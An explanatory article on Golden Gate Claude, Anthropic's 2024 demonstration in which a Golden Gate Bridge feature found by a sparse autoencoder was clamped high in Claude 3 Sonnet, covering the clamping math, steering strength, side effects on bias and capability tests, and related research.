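# Golden Gate Claude: how amplifying one concept made it intrude everywhere

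## What Golden Gate Claude was

Golden Gate Claude was an experimental version of Anthropic's large language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The company let the public talk to it for 24 hours in May 2024. Anthropic's researchers had located the activity inside the model that represents the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, and in this version they held that activity artificially high. As a result, the model brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions about pets, recipes and spare cash.

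### The release

On 21 May 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside neural networks, published a paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized production model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported that the team had found millions of internal representations of concepts, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and that turning one up or down changed the model's output. On 23 May, according to *Timeline of Claude*, Anthropic put online a version of the model with the bridge representation turned up. Anyone could talk to it by clicking a small bridge logo on claude.ai, the company's chat site. A notice on the page read: "Don't expect 'reasonable' responses from this model."

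Anthropic gave three examples in its announcement. If a user asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. If asked for a love story, it would write about a car that cannot wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. If asked what it imagined it looked like, it would probably say that it looked like the Golden Gate Bridge.

The first two of these are open requests with many acceptable answers, and paying a bridge toll is one way to spend money. Users also recorded cases in which the bridge did more damage to the answer. In a short blog post, *Golden Gate Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison described asking for names for a pet pelican. The first suggestion was "Golden Gate", with the explanation that it suited the bird's orange color and its suspension cables. Willison also asked for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels. Partway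 through, the recipe included instructions to wipe away any fog and pour the chocolate over a "bridge/brick combination", which would stay open to pedestrians. The result no longer worked as a recipe, which has much less room for a bridge than a love story does.

Sometimes the model gave an otherwise normal answer and just added a mention of the bridge. *golden gate claude, round 1* (riceissa, 2024) records a long conversation from 24 May. When the user, riceissa, first asked who it was, the model said as usual that it was Claude, an AI created by Anthropic, with no physical form. It added that it was "particularly fascinated by" the bridge. All of these cases can be called intrusion, meaning that a concept appears in the output although the request gives no reason for it.

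*Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024), a post from the NeuroAI Lab at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a less serious exercise. A lab member showed Golden Gate Claude's replies to Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, as if they came from a neurologist's interview with a dementia patient. Opus listed perseveration (returning to a subject after the conversation has moved on) and confabulation, with grammar and fluency intact. The diagnosis is weak evidence because the framing strongly suggested dementia, but the combination of symptoms fairly describes the transcripts, in which fluent sentences keep returning to one subject. The post says the demonstration lasted "a few days", but Anthropic's notice gives 24 hours, and Willison saw the model disappear after about that long.

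### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text that can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. For Claude, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. It answers questions the same way. It computes how probable each possible next token is given all the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A reply of 700 characters takes about 200 rounds. The choice is partly random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature, so the same question can get different answers. A single saved conversation with Golden Gate Claude is therefore weak evidence of how the model usually behaved.

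A model's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. Its activations are numbers it computes from a text using those weights, and they change from token to token. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) refers to billions of computations for every word. The model learned the strategies in those computations during training, and its developers do not understand most of them. Golden Gate Claude had the same weights as the ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet, but the researchers intervened on its activations.

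To see where they intervened, one needs a rough idea of how the network passes information along. Claude is a transformer, a type of neural network that consists of a stack of layers. For every token position the transformer keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers that all the layers share. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. The teaching notes of Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, trace the idea to an earlier Anthropic paper on the mathematics of transformers. *The Residual Stream*, an introductory text, breaks the work of each component into three steps: read the current vector, compute something from it, add the result to the vector. If *x* is the vector that a component receives and *f*(*x*) is what the component computes, then the vector it passes on is

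*x* + *f*(*x*).

Each component adds to the stream without overwriting it, so a later component can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite. The components pass information to each other only through the stream, so a change that a researcher makes at a middle layer reaches every later layer.

The remaining problem is knowing which change to make. In a plain-language post about the 2024 paper, Anthropic described the model's internal state as a long list of numbers without a clear meaning. Each number is the activation of one neuron. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each concept is spread across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Patterns of activation across neurons match concepts more closely. Such a pattern is a direction in the space of activations, and researchers call it a feature if it represents, at least roughly, one concept. The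 further the activations extend in that direction, the more active the feature is.

Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features. The bridge feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and more weakly to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. On an average token, fewer than 300 of the millions of features were active, so the bridge feature would normally be zero in a text about pretzels.

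### Steering, fine-tuning and prompting

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Clamping is a kind of steering that holds a feature at a fixed value. In the paper's experiments, Templeton and colleagues clamped features for every input and at every token position. This explains much of what users saw. Normally the bridge feature's activation rises and falls with the subject of the text. When clamped, it stays high throughout a pretzel recipe, so the upper layers compute each next token from a signal that would otherwise accompany text about the bridge.

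The two more familiar ways to change a model's behavior are fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further, either by imitation of examples or by reward. This changes the weights, so the result is in effect a new model. Anthropic applied the steering to Claude 3 Sonnet after fine-tuning had turned it from a text predictor into a helpful assistant. A system prompt is text, usually instructions, that a company attaches to every conversation and that the model processes together with the user's words. It doesn't change the weights.

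*From Weights to Activations* (2026) compares a model's behavior to a path through a landscape. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, a prompt sends the model along a different path, and steering deflects the path as the model follows it. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) also treats steering as a third way to change behavior, alongside changing weights and prompting. In its experiments, steering worked on behavioral tasks, such as those involving bias, sentiment and moral preferences, but brought little benefit on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. This fits Anthropic's comment that manipulating features had added no new capabilities to Claude. In Golden Gate Claude, steering made the model's existing concept of the bridge more prominent.

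According to Anthropic's announcement, the demonstration worked by making "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. It said nobody had asked the model to play-act, given it a system prompt telling it to pretend to be a bridge, or used extra training data to turn it into a different model. The word "precise" describes the target, one feature among millions, better than the effects, which reached most of the model's answers.

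The distinction matters because if the bridge had come from a system prompt, every mention would have been an act of compliance, and we would learn little from the transcripts about what happens when a concept is strong inside a model. Prompts also seem to affect a model's activations differently. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) treated prompting as a form of steering and found that a prompt intervenes strongly on some tokens and barely on others, a pattern that popular steering methods do not reproduce. A clamp that fixes the same level at every token is very different from this pattern.

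The difference also shows in the output. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to recreate the demonstration on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, with the Eiffel Tower in place of the bridge. Louapre also gave the unsteered model a system prompt telling it to refer to the tower in every response. Another language model then graded answers to 400 requests, giving separate scores from 0 to 2 for mentioning the tower, doing what the request asked, and fluency. The prompted model did better on all three. Its fluency score was 1.55, against 0.78 for the basic version of steering. On a combined score, which drops to zero if any one of the three does, it reached 1.67 against 0.44. The test covered only one small model and one concept, and later refinements improved the steering somewhat. Still, prompting got the tower into the answers with much less loss of quality, so Golden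 Gate Claude's strangeness may come more from the steering method than from the model's repeated return to one subject.

Fine-tuning also differs from steering in that it adjusts the weights according to results, so it can in principle encourage a behavior where the situation calls for it and discourage it elsewhere. Nobody rewarded Golden Gate Claude for bringing up the bridge or penalized it for doing so in a recipe. The clamp's effects are therefore not direct evidence of what training toward the same target would have done.

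### What Anthropic did not publish

The announcement does not give the value at which Anthropic clamped the feature in the public version. The figure of ten times the maximum comes from an example in the paper, in which Templeton and colleagues set the bridge feature to ten times the highest activation observed in the autoencoder's training data, and the model identified itself as the bridge. Their experiments typically used values between −10 and 10 times that maximum.

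The saved conversations don't show whether the public model had a weaker clamp than the one in the paper's example. When riceissa asked "who are you?", the public model answered that it was Claude, an AI without a physical form. A weaker clamp could explain this answer, but so could the difference in questions (the paper's example used one about physical form) or random sampling, which can produce different answers even to the same question.

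There is also no count of how often the bridge appeared. Anthropic wrote that it came up in response to "most queries" in the announcement and "almost any query" in its post on the paper. Willison thought it was "likely" to come up whatever the question, and UCSF NeuroAI Lab said it appeared in every output. These are impressions, and they differ slightly. Collections of screenshots would not give a rate either, because people keep and share the funniest replies.

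Outsiders could not repeat the experiment because Claude's weights are not public and Anthropic did not disclose which layer it meant by the middle layer. In November 2025, Louapre knew of no public reproduction. Outsiders who want measurements have to use other models and other concepts, and judge how far the results apply to Claude.

The demonstration does not show whether making a target strong inside a system also makes the system obsessive about it, or whether the obsession came from forcing the concept into every token, relevant or not. It also does not show whether installing the target in the weights through training would have the same effect. These questions matter for, among other things, proposals to give AI systems a surrogate goal, an added goal of no importance in itself that is meant to draw threats away from the system's original goals. The surrogate goal would have to be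 strong enough to attract the threats, but it would be of little practical use if the system could then talk about nothing else.

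## How one concept was amplified inside the model

Anthropic's researchers used the same sparse autoencoder to find the bridge feature and to amplify it, so how they built the autoencoder explains much of what clamping the feature did.

### The sparse autoencoder

Templeton and colleagues worked from two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents each concept as a direction in its activations. The superposition hypothesis is that the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. If both are true, the activations at any token are a sum of a few directions from a very large set, each multiplied by a strength. With enough examples of these sums, it should be possible to work out the directions and strengths.

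A sparse autoencoder does this with two layers. The first, the encoder, takes the activation vector *x* and computes a strength *a*ᵢ(*x*) for every feature *i*. Each strength is a weighted sum of the entries of *x* plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. The second layer, the decoder, has a direction *d*ᵢ of length one for every feature, and it rebuilds the vector from the strengths:

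*x̂* = *b* + *a*₁(*x*)*d*₁ + *a*₂(*x*)*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ(*x*)*d*ₙ

Here *x̂* is the reconstruction, *b* is a fixed vector, and *n* is the number of features in the dictionary. Training adjusts both layers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over many tokens:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*a*₁(*x*) + *a*₂(*x*) + … + *a*ₙ(*x*))

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total strength of all features, which pushes most of them to zero. The penalty also makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate the strengths that are not zero, a known side effect called shrinkage. The number λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy is traded for sparsity. The team set it to 5, after rescaling the activations to a standard average size. Nobody specifies in advance which concepts the dictionary should contain, so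 researchers must work out afterwards what each direction represents, if anything.

The team trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features (33,554,432 in the largest). All three read the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The team chose the stream over the MLP layers partly because it is smaller, so the autoencoders need less compute. The stream also adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, so a concept that several layers compute in pieces should be in one place by the middle of the model. The team expected to find abstract concepts there too.

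Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction from them explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The team called these features dead, and the remaining 12 million or so were in use.

Whether a concept gets its own feature seems to depend largely on how often it appears in text. Among the chemical elements, cities, animals and foods the team checked, a concept had about an even chance of having its own feature if its frequency was roughly one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that is about one mention in 12 million tokens. The Golden Gate Bridge is presumably mentioned much more often than that. Some London boroughs are apparently mentioned too rarely, since the team found features for only about 60%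 of them, although the model could list them all.

### How the team tied a feature to the bridge

The bridge feature has the label 34M/31164353, meaning number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary. It was the most active feature on the word "Bridge" in the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge". The next four on that word were more general:

- the word "bridge" in several languages
- words in phrases containing "Golden Gate"
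- the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu

Templeton and colleagues then looked at the texts that activated the feature most strongly, and the examples they published all name the bridge. They also had Claude 3 Opus grade roughly 1,000 activations on a scale from 0, where the concept is irrelevant to the whole context, to 3, where it cleanly identifies the activating text. Strong activations scored high, but weak ones scored much lower.

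The feature also responded to text in other languages. The team took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Japanese, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. In every language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features. It also ranked first for a picture of the bridge, after the team excluded features that were active on a picture of Taylor Swift. The image result is more surprising because the autoencoder's training data contained no images.

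Comparing feature directions provided a further check. The features closest in direction to the bridge feature included those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist regions on other continents, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still.

Most of these tests check whether the bridge is present when the feature is active. The team said it had more difficulty rigorously measuring the reverse, which is how reliably text about the bridge activates the feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a method that collects 15 texts that activate a feature, has a language model write similar ones, and counts how many of the new texts also activate it. Some features with a clear interpretation did poorly. One possible cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails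 to activate because a more specific one activates instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists absorption among the standard things to check in a sparse autoencoder. The Wikipedia check covered only a few sentences, so the bridge feature could also fail to activate on some text about the bridge. Such gaps would matter for detecting the concept but much less for steering, because a clamp sets the feature's value whether or not it would have been active.

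A feature can also respond reliably to a concept yet have little effect on what the model writes. Templeton and colleagues gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then switched off each active feature in turn to measure its effect on the answer. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten that affected the answer most. The team therefore had to change the bridge feature to show that it influences the output.

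### Clamping, step by step

The paper's appendix on methods describes the procedure, which is the same for any feature in the dictionary. (The team also used it on features tied to hatred and to the assistant role.)

1. Run the model up to the middle layer and take the activation vector *x* at a token position.
2. Pass *x* through the autoencoder to get the reconstruction, SAE(*x*). Whatever the reconstruction misses is the error: error(*x*) = *x* − SAE(*x*).
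3. In the reconstruction, replace the strength of the chosen feature, *a*(*x*), with *k* · *a*ₘₐₓ. Here *a*ₘₐₓ is the highest strength observed in the autoencoder's training data and *k* is the multiple that the researchers choose.
4. Add the error back unchanged, and run the remaining layers on the result.
5. Do this at every token position of every input.

There is a simpler way to write the result. If *d* is the direction of the chosen feature, step 3 takes *a*(*x*)*d* out of the reconstruction and puts *k* · *a*ₘₐₓ*d* in its place. The new vector is therefore

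*x*′ = SAE(*x*) − *a*(*x*)*d* + *k* · *a*ₘₐₓ*d* + error(*x*).

Since SAE(*x*) and error(*x*) add up to *x*, this is the same as

*x*′ = *x* + (*k* · *a*ₘₐₓ − *a*(*x*))*d*.

The clamp moves the activations along one direction, by an amount that depends on how active the feature already was. The rest of the autoencoder doesn't affect the result. The reconstruction misses up to a third of the variance, but this doesn't matter because the team adds the missing part back. If they had passed on only the modified reconstruction, the later layers would have received a degraded vector, and it would have been hard to tell damage caused by the autoencoder from the effect of amplifying the bridge feature.

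This differs from the more common kind of steering, which adds a fixed vector. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the residual stream has only three dimensions, the bridge direction is *d* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the feature's observed maximum is 2, and *k* is 10. The clamp then holds the feature at 20. The comparable fixed vector is 20*d*, or (12, 16, 0).

| Invented example | Pretzel recipe | Text about the bridge |
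|---|---|---|
| Activations *x* | (3, −3, 2) | (2, 1, 1) |
| Bridge strength *a*(*x*) | 0 | 2 |
| Push from the clamp | 20 | 18 |
| Result with the clamp | (15, 13, 2) | (12.8, 15.4, 1) |
| Push from the fixed vector | 20 | 20 |
| Result with the fixed vector | (15, 13, 2) | (14, 17, 1) |

On the pretzel recipe the two methods do exactly the same thing. They differ only where the bridge feature is already active, because the clamp raises the feature to 20 while the fixed vector adds 20 to its current value. At ten times the maximum the difference is small, since the clamp still adds between nine and ten times the maximum for any strength in the observed range. The difference is large at low settings. With *k* at 0.5, the clamp would push a pretzel recipe toward the bridge and a text about the bridge away from it, which a fixed vector cannot do.

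In practice, the choice of direction may matter more than the choice between clamping and adding. Templeton and colleagues took seven concepts for which clamping had worked and built a simpler steering vector for each by subtracting the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. The simple vector worked about as well as the feature for two concepts, but only the feature gave useful results for the other five. The comparison used few example texts per concept, usually one or two, and the team noted that simple vectors might do as well or better with more.

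### Why the natural maximum was not enough

The researchers had to clamp the feature at ten times *a*ₘₐₓ, the highest value they had observed, even though *a*ₘₐₓ itself goes with text that is plainly about the bridge. They found that interesting results typically required values outside the observed range, although values that were far too high made the output nonsensical.

They suspected this was because they changed only one feature at a time. In ordinary text about the bridge, several related features are active together, such as the four that accompany the bridge feature on the word "Bridge". A clamp raises one of them and leaves the others at their level in the pretzel recipe, usually zero. That one feature may then need to be much stronger than usual to match the normal effect of the whole group. The explanation is plausible, but the team did not report testing it, for example by raising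 the whole group to natural levels.

Shrinkage could also contribute. If the autoencoder underestimates feature strengths, the recorded maximum is too low, and ten times that maximum is less extreme than it sounds. The paper does not make this connection, and shrinkage seems unlikely to account for a factor of ten.

### Why the bridge appeared everywhere

The formula explains the first part of the intrusion, which is documented. The clamp sets the bridge feature to the same strength in a pretzel recipe as in a guidebook to San Francisco, so the strength no longer depends on the context.

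The later layers probably respond to the clamped value as if the bridge were relevant. Their weights come from training, where a high value meant that it was, and they receive no signal that the clamped value is artificial. This explanation is partly inference. The team did not publish a layer-by-layer trace showing this for the bridge, but two of its other experiments fit the explanation well.

In two experiments by Templeton and colleagues, clamping a feature made the model's output contradict the code in its prompt. In one, they asked for the output of a short program that multiplies 1 by 2. The ordinary model correctly answered 2. When they clamped a feature for addition at five times its maximum, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. In the other, they clamped a feature for errors in code at three times its maximum, and the model invented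 an error message for a program that had no error.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a mathematical version of this idea. They treat a model as if it held a degree of belief in a concept, such as a persona it might adopt, and measure the belief in log odds, the logarithm of the probability for divided by the probability against. Three quantities then add up:

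log odds = starting level + effect of steering + evidence from the context

The effect of steering is proportional to the size of the steering vector and is the same for every input. Evidence from the context grows more slowly than the number of examples *N* in the prompt, as *N* to the power 1 − α, where α is a constant fitted to the data.

Each sentence the model writes about the bridge becomes part of its input for the next one. The clamp acts on the middle layer, so it cannot directly affect earlier layers, which respond to the bridge only once it is in the text. After the model has written "Golden Gate", those layers process a text that does mention the bridge, and related features that the clamp left at zero can become active in the normal way. This feedback would make further mentions more likely, but it is inferred from the architecture, and nobody has measured it in Golden Gate Claude.

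Some invented numbers show how strongly steering and a mention of the bridge could combine. Suppose the log odds of the bridge coming up in a pretzel recipe are −7, a probability of about 0.1%. If steering adds 6, the log odds rise to −1 and the probability to 27%. If one mention of the bridge then adds another 2, the probability rises to 73%. Without steering, the same mention would have raised it only from 0.1% to 0.7%. A stray mention that would normally have little effect can therefore change the subject when steering has already raised the odds.

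Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula on yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism, with up to 128 example exchanges in the prompt. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The formula's predictions for steering strengths it had not been fitted to closely matched the model's actual probabilities, with a correlation of 0.98. These results support the general form of the explanation more than any particular number, because their setup differed from Golden Gate Claude's in several ways. The researchers steered with differences of averages rather than autoencoder features, and they put the examples in the prompt, whereas Golden Gate Claude generated its own. The formula also held only for moderate strengths, and a clamp at ten times the maximum may well be outside that range.

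### Does the feature really stand for the bridge?

Soon after the demonstration ended, a researcher whose own team had trained sparse autoencoders questioned the feature's name in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*. The critic wrote that, by Anthropic's own grading, the bridge is irrelevant to the text in the median case where the feature is active. The critic argued that the name fits only at very high strengths, which make up less than 10% of the feature's activations, a rough estimate read from Anthropic's graph.

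The critic accepted that the feature does correspond to the bridge at very high strengths, and that Golden Gate Claude had helped to show this. The objection was mainly to other uses of features, such as alarms. Turning a feature up to ten times its maximum can work even if its weak activations mean something else, but using a feature as an alarm is harder. Shutting down an AI system whenever its code error feature was active would lead to many false alarms, and a higher threshold would miss some real errors.

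Templeton and colleagues reported that the feature becomes less specific as its activation weakens, and suggested several possible reasons. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present. The feature might respond weakly to related things, such as other San Francisco landmarks. The autoencoder might also separate concepts imperfectly, or the description of the feature might be slightly wrong. The researchers were not very worried, because the largest activations affect the model's behavior most. They also found that setting weak activations to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse.

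One reply to the LessWrong post similarly argued that it would be fairer to weight each activation by its strength than to count them all equally, because removing small activations harms a model's predictions less than removing large ones. Weighting would raise the bridge's share above what a plain count gives, though nobody in the discussion calculated by how much. The commenter still thought the objection had some force, because other parts of the model may use the weak activations, and a researcher who ignores them will then misunderstand those parts. The critic agreed that this was the worry and suggested treating a feature as active only above about half its maximum when interpreting it.

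Later work gives the critic some support. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) noted that many features are interpretable only at high strengths, so they trained dictionaries in which each feature is either on or off, with no weak activations. Most of their experiments used a small open model, SmolLM2-135M, and a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. The average feature became easier to interpret, but the reconstructions got worse. The dictionaries also contained more features that were active extremely often and that the researchers could not interpret, including one that was active on over half of all tokens. When they weighted features by how often they were active, the improvement disappeared. They suspect that the information in the weak activations had moved into these new features, which would mean that weak activations are not just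 noise.

The dispute makes little difference to the clamp. If the bridge feature is active at a tenth of its maximum in a text unrelated to the bridge, the push in the formula for *x*′ is 9.9 times the maximum instead of 10. The evidence has a more serious gap at high activations. No text in the autoencoder's training data produced even twice the recorded maximum, so natural examples cannot show what the direction represents in the model at ten times that level. The only evidence for that range is what the model wrote when the researchers clamped the feature there.

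## How the output changes as the amplification grows

As researchers turn up one concept in a language model, the output usually passes through four stages. At low strengths it doesn't visibly change. Then the concept appears in some answers, and later in nearly all of them, often making the model handle the request less well. At very high strengths the model stops producing language and repeats the same token. Anthropic has not published a series of outputs for the bridge feature at rising strengths, so the evidence for these stages comes from scattered examples in Claude 3 Sonnet and more systematic measurements in smaller open models.

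### Examples from Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues usually set features to between −10 and 10 times their observed maximum, and found that the strength needed for an interesting effect within that range varied by feature. Setting a transit infrastructure feature to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have. At around ±100 times a feature's maximum, the model typically broke down, for example by repeating one token indefinitely.

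Negative values can also have clear effects. When the team clamped the code error feature to a large negative value and showed the model a program with a bug, the model predicted what the program would have produced without the bug.

A later Anthropic experiment shows the middle stages. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) gives three outputs from Claude 3 Sonnet for a feature labeled "gender bias awareness". Asked to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and", the model without steering offered six endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At a steering factor of 5, it gave one ending, with "she", and added remarks about nursing as a historically female profession. At a factor of 12, it talked about the lack of men in elementary teaching instead of completing the sentence. These are single samples, but Golden Gate Claude's transcripts also include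 both normal answers with the concept added and outputs where the concept replaced the answer.

### Why mentions can start suddenly

Even if steering has a smooth effect inside the model, a user can see a sudden change. Let *p* be the chance that the next token begins a mention of the bridge, and suppose, as in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, that steering raises the log odds of *p* in proportion to the strength *s*:

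log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = starting level + *c* · *s*

Here *c* is a constant that says how strongly the steering direction favors bridge words. The chance of at least one mention in an answer of *n* tokens is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose the answer has 300 tokens and *p* starts at one in a million, an invented figure that might be about right for a pretzel recipe.

| Rise in log odds | Chance per token | Chance of at least one mention | Expected mentions |
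|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.0003 |
| 3 | 0.002% | 0.6% | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.015% | 4.4% | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.11% | 28% | 0.3 |
| 9 | 0.8% | 91% | 2.4 |
| 11 | 5.6% | almost 100% | 17 |
| 16 | 90% | almost 100% | 270 |

Someone reading a handful of answers would probably notice nothing up to a rise of 5, but would find the bridge in nearly every answer at a rise of 9, an increase in strength of only 80%. At a rise of 16, nine out of ten tokens would begin a mention, and the output would no longer be coherent text.

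The starting level matters as much as the strength. A question about weekend trips might start at one in 10,000. A rise of 4.4 gives it a 91% chance of a mention, but gives the pretzel recipe only about a 2.4% chance. The same setting can look like an obsession on some requests and have no visible effect on others.

The example assumes that tokens are independent, although a first mention probably makes further ones more likely. This affects the number of mentions but not the chance of the first one, so it doesn't change when mentions start. The example also assumes that every token has the same starting chance, which is fairly harmless as long as the chances are small, because the result then depends mainly on their average. The assumptions that log odds rise linearly and that steering doesn't change the rest of the text are more doubtful.

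### The theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyzed these questions mathematically for a simplified language model. Their steering vector is of the simple kind, a difference of average activations. For each token *z*, they define a number *M*(*z*): the average log probability of *z* after texts with the concept, minus the same average after texts without it. A high *M*(*z*) means that the token is typical of the concept. If the model has learned its training data perfectly, it follows from their definitions that steering with strength α changes the probability of *z* from *p*(*z*) to

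*p*(*z*) · exp(α*M*(*z*)) / *S*,

where *S* is the sum of *p* · exp(α*M*) over all tokens and makes the probabilities add up to one.

The log odds between any two tokens change in a straight line here, but the log odds of one token against all the others do not, because the others are changing too. A token gains probability only while its *M* is above the average *M* of the tokens the model is likely to produce at that strength. That average rises with the strength and passes the *M* of one token after another, so most tokens become more likely at first, peak and then decline. Only those with the highest *M* keep rising. In a model steered toward the bridge, "fog" might become more likely at moderate strengths and then less likely as "Golden" gains probability. At the highest strengths only one or a few tokens remain likely, which would explain the repetition.

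The theory predicts that the combined probability of a concept's tokens follows an S-shaped curve, which may be stretched in places. The worked example is the special case without stretching. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also note that a concept can become more likely long before it appears in sampled answers, as in the upper rows of the table.

Unlike the simplified model, real transformers rescale the residual stream before computing the output, so at extreme strengths only the steering direction matters. The researchers proved that the output then no longer depends on the prompt, so the model would respond the same way to a request for a pretzel recipe as to a request for a love story.

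The theory also describes the cost. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts text, and for small α it increases by about

½ · *V* · α²,

where *V* is the variance of *M* over the tokens the model might produce, averaged over contexts. Doubling a small strength thus makes the damage about four times as large. Weak steering is nearly free but never quite free. The formula holds only near zero, since the damage levels off once the output ignores the prompt.

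Experiments on eleven language models mostly agreed with the theory. The team steered toward 12 concepts, including joy, lying and mathematics, and sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength. Another model judged whether the concept was present. The concept's frequency usually followed an S-shaped curve as steering strength increased. In the exceptions, punctuation sometimes became the most likely token, and the output degenerated without expressing the concept. The experiments did not cover autoencoder features, and the theory assumes that each text belongs to only one concept. Still, where the bridge feature is inactive, clamping it has the same effect as adding a fixed vector, so similar behavior seems likely.

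### Side effects in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured how steering affects the capabilities of the model behind Golden Gate Claude. The researchers steered 29 features related to social bias and political views, each at nine factors between −20 and 20, and gave the model two multiple-choice tests, MMLU on many academic subjects and PubMedQA on biomedical research. For all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The results on PubMedQA were similar. At high factors the model was sometimes unusable.

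Anthropic refers to the earlier paper for the details of its method. If the factors are in the same units, clamping the bridge feature at ten times its maximum goes to twice the upper end of the safe range, so some of Golden Gate Claude's mistakes may reflect a general loss of ability. This is a guess, because Anthropic did not publish test scores for the feature.

The safe range is a poor guide to intrusion because it is based on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a letter and has no room for remarks about a bridge. In the nurse example, the model was already adding comments about gender at a factor of 5, inside the range where its test scores were fine.

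Steering within the safe range also changed answers on subjects that seemed unrelated to the feature. Anthropic tested this with BBQ, a test of social bias in question answering, and with questions on abortion and immigration. Moving the gender bias awareness feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. Moving a feature for opposition to abortion over the same range increased the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22%, while a feature specifically about immigration increased it by only about 4%. Anthropic labeled the features by the texts that activate them, and these labels don't always predict what steering will do. Each estimate used ten sampled answers per question, so small differences may be noise.

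Prompts also had side effects. Durmus reports that instructions to take a position on abortion moved the share of anti-immigration answers between 16% and 51%. At least some of the spillover therefore probably comes from how the model associates political views, rather than from steering itself. Stronger wording did not always have a stronger effect. An instruction to oppose abortion "generally" led to 83% anti-abortion answers, while one to oppose it "strongly" led to 68%.

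### Measurements in open models

Louapre's Eiffel Tower experiment is the closest public equivalent to a dose-response curve for Golden Gate Claude. The tower feature came from layer 15 of the model's 32. Its highest observed activation was 4.77, and the typical size of the whole activation vector at that layer was about 15. Louapre added the feature's direction at increasing strengths and had a language model grade the answers to 50 requests.

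At low strengths the answers were the same as usual. Mentions of the tower began fairly abruptly when the added vector reached about half the typical activation size, and the scores for fluency and for following the request dropped at the same time. The best strength was also near this point, at roughly twice the feature's maximum. Beyond a narrow range the mentions declined again because the model was writing strings such as "E E E E E".

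No single strength worked for both a question about the model's identity and a request for business ideas. When asked who it was, the model described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8, except perhaps a slight taste for French food and culture, but clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

This variation is easy to miss in the averages. At the best strength, answers averaged 0.78 out of 2 for fluency, 1.03 for mentioning the tower and 1.35 for doing what the request asked. Each answer's combined score is the harmonic mean of the three (three divided by the sum of 1/score). The average combined score was 0.44, but it would have been about 1.0 if every answer had matched the averages, so good scores on the three measures often came in different answers.

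Louapre also tried to improve the steering:

- Clamping the feature led to more mentions than adding a fixed vector, without making the answers worse.
- A lower temperature and a penalty on repeated tokens made the text more fluent.
- Steering two or eight tower features together was only marginally better than steering one.

The last result is weak evidence against the idea that Anthropic needed such high values because it raised the bridge feature without the features that usually activate with it. The evidence is weak because the eight features were spread over four layers and may have been near-duplicates, and the search for good strengths was noisy.

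The setting used for Claude 3 Sonnet, ten times the feature's maximum, does not carry over to other models. In Llama, strengths above 20, about four times the tower feature's maximum, almost always produced gibberish, and ten times the maximum would have been about three times the size of the entire activation vector. Louapre could not say why Claude could still write sentences at ten times the maximum. The bridge feature's maximum may be much smaller relative to Claude's activations, but Anthropic has not published that ratio.

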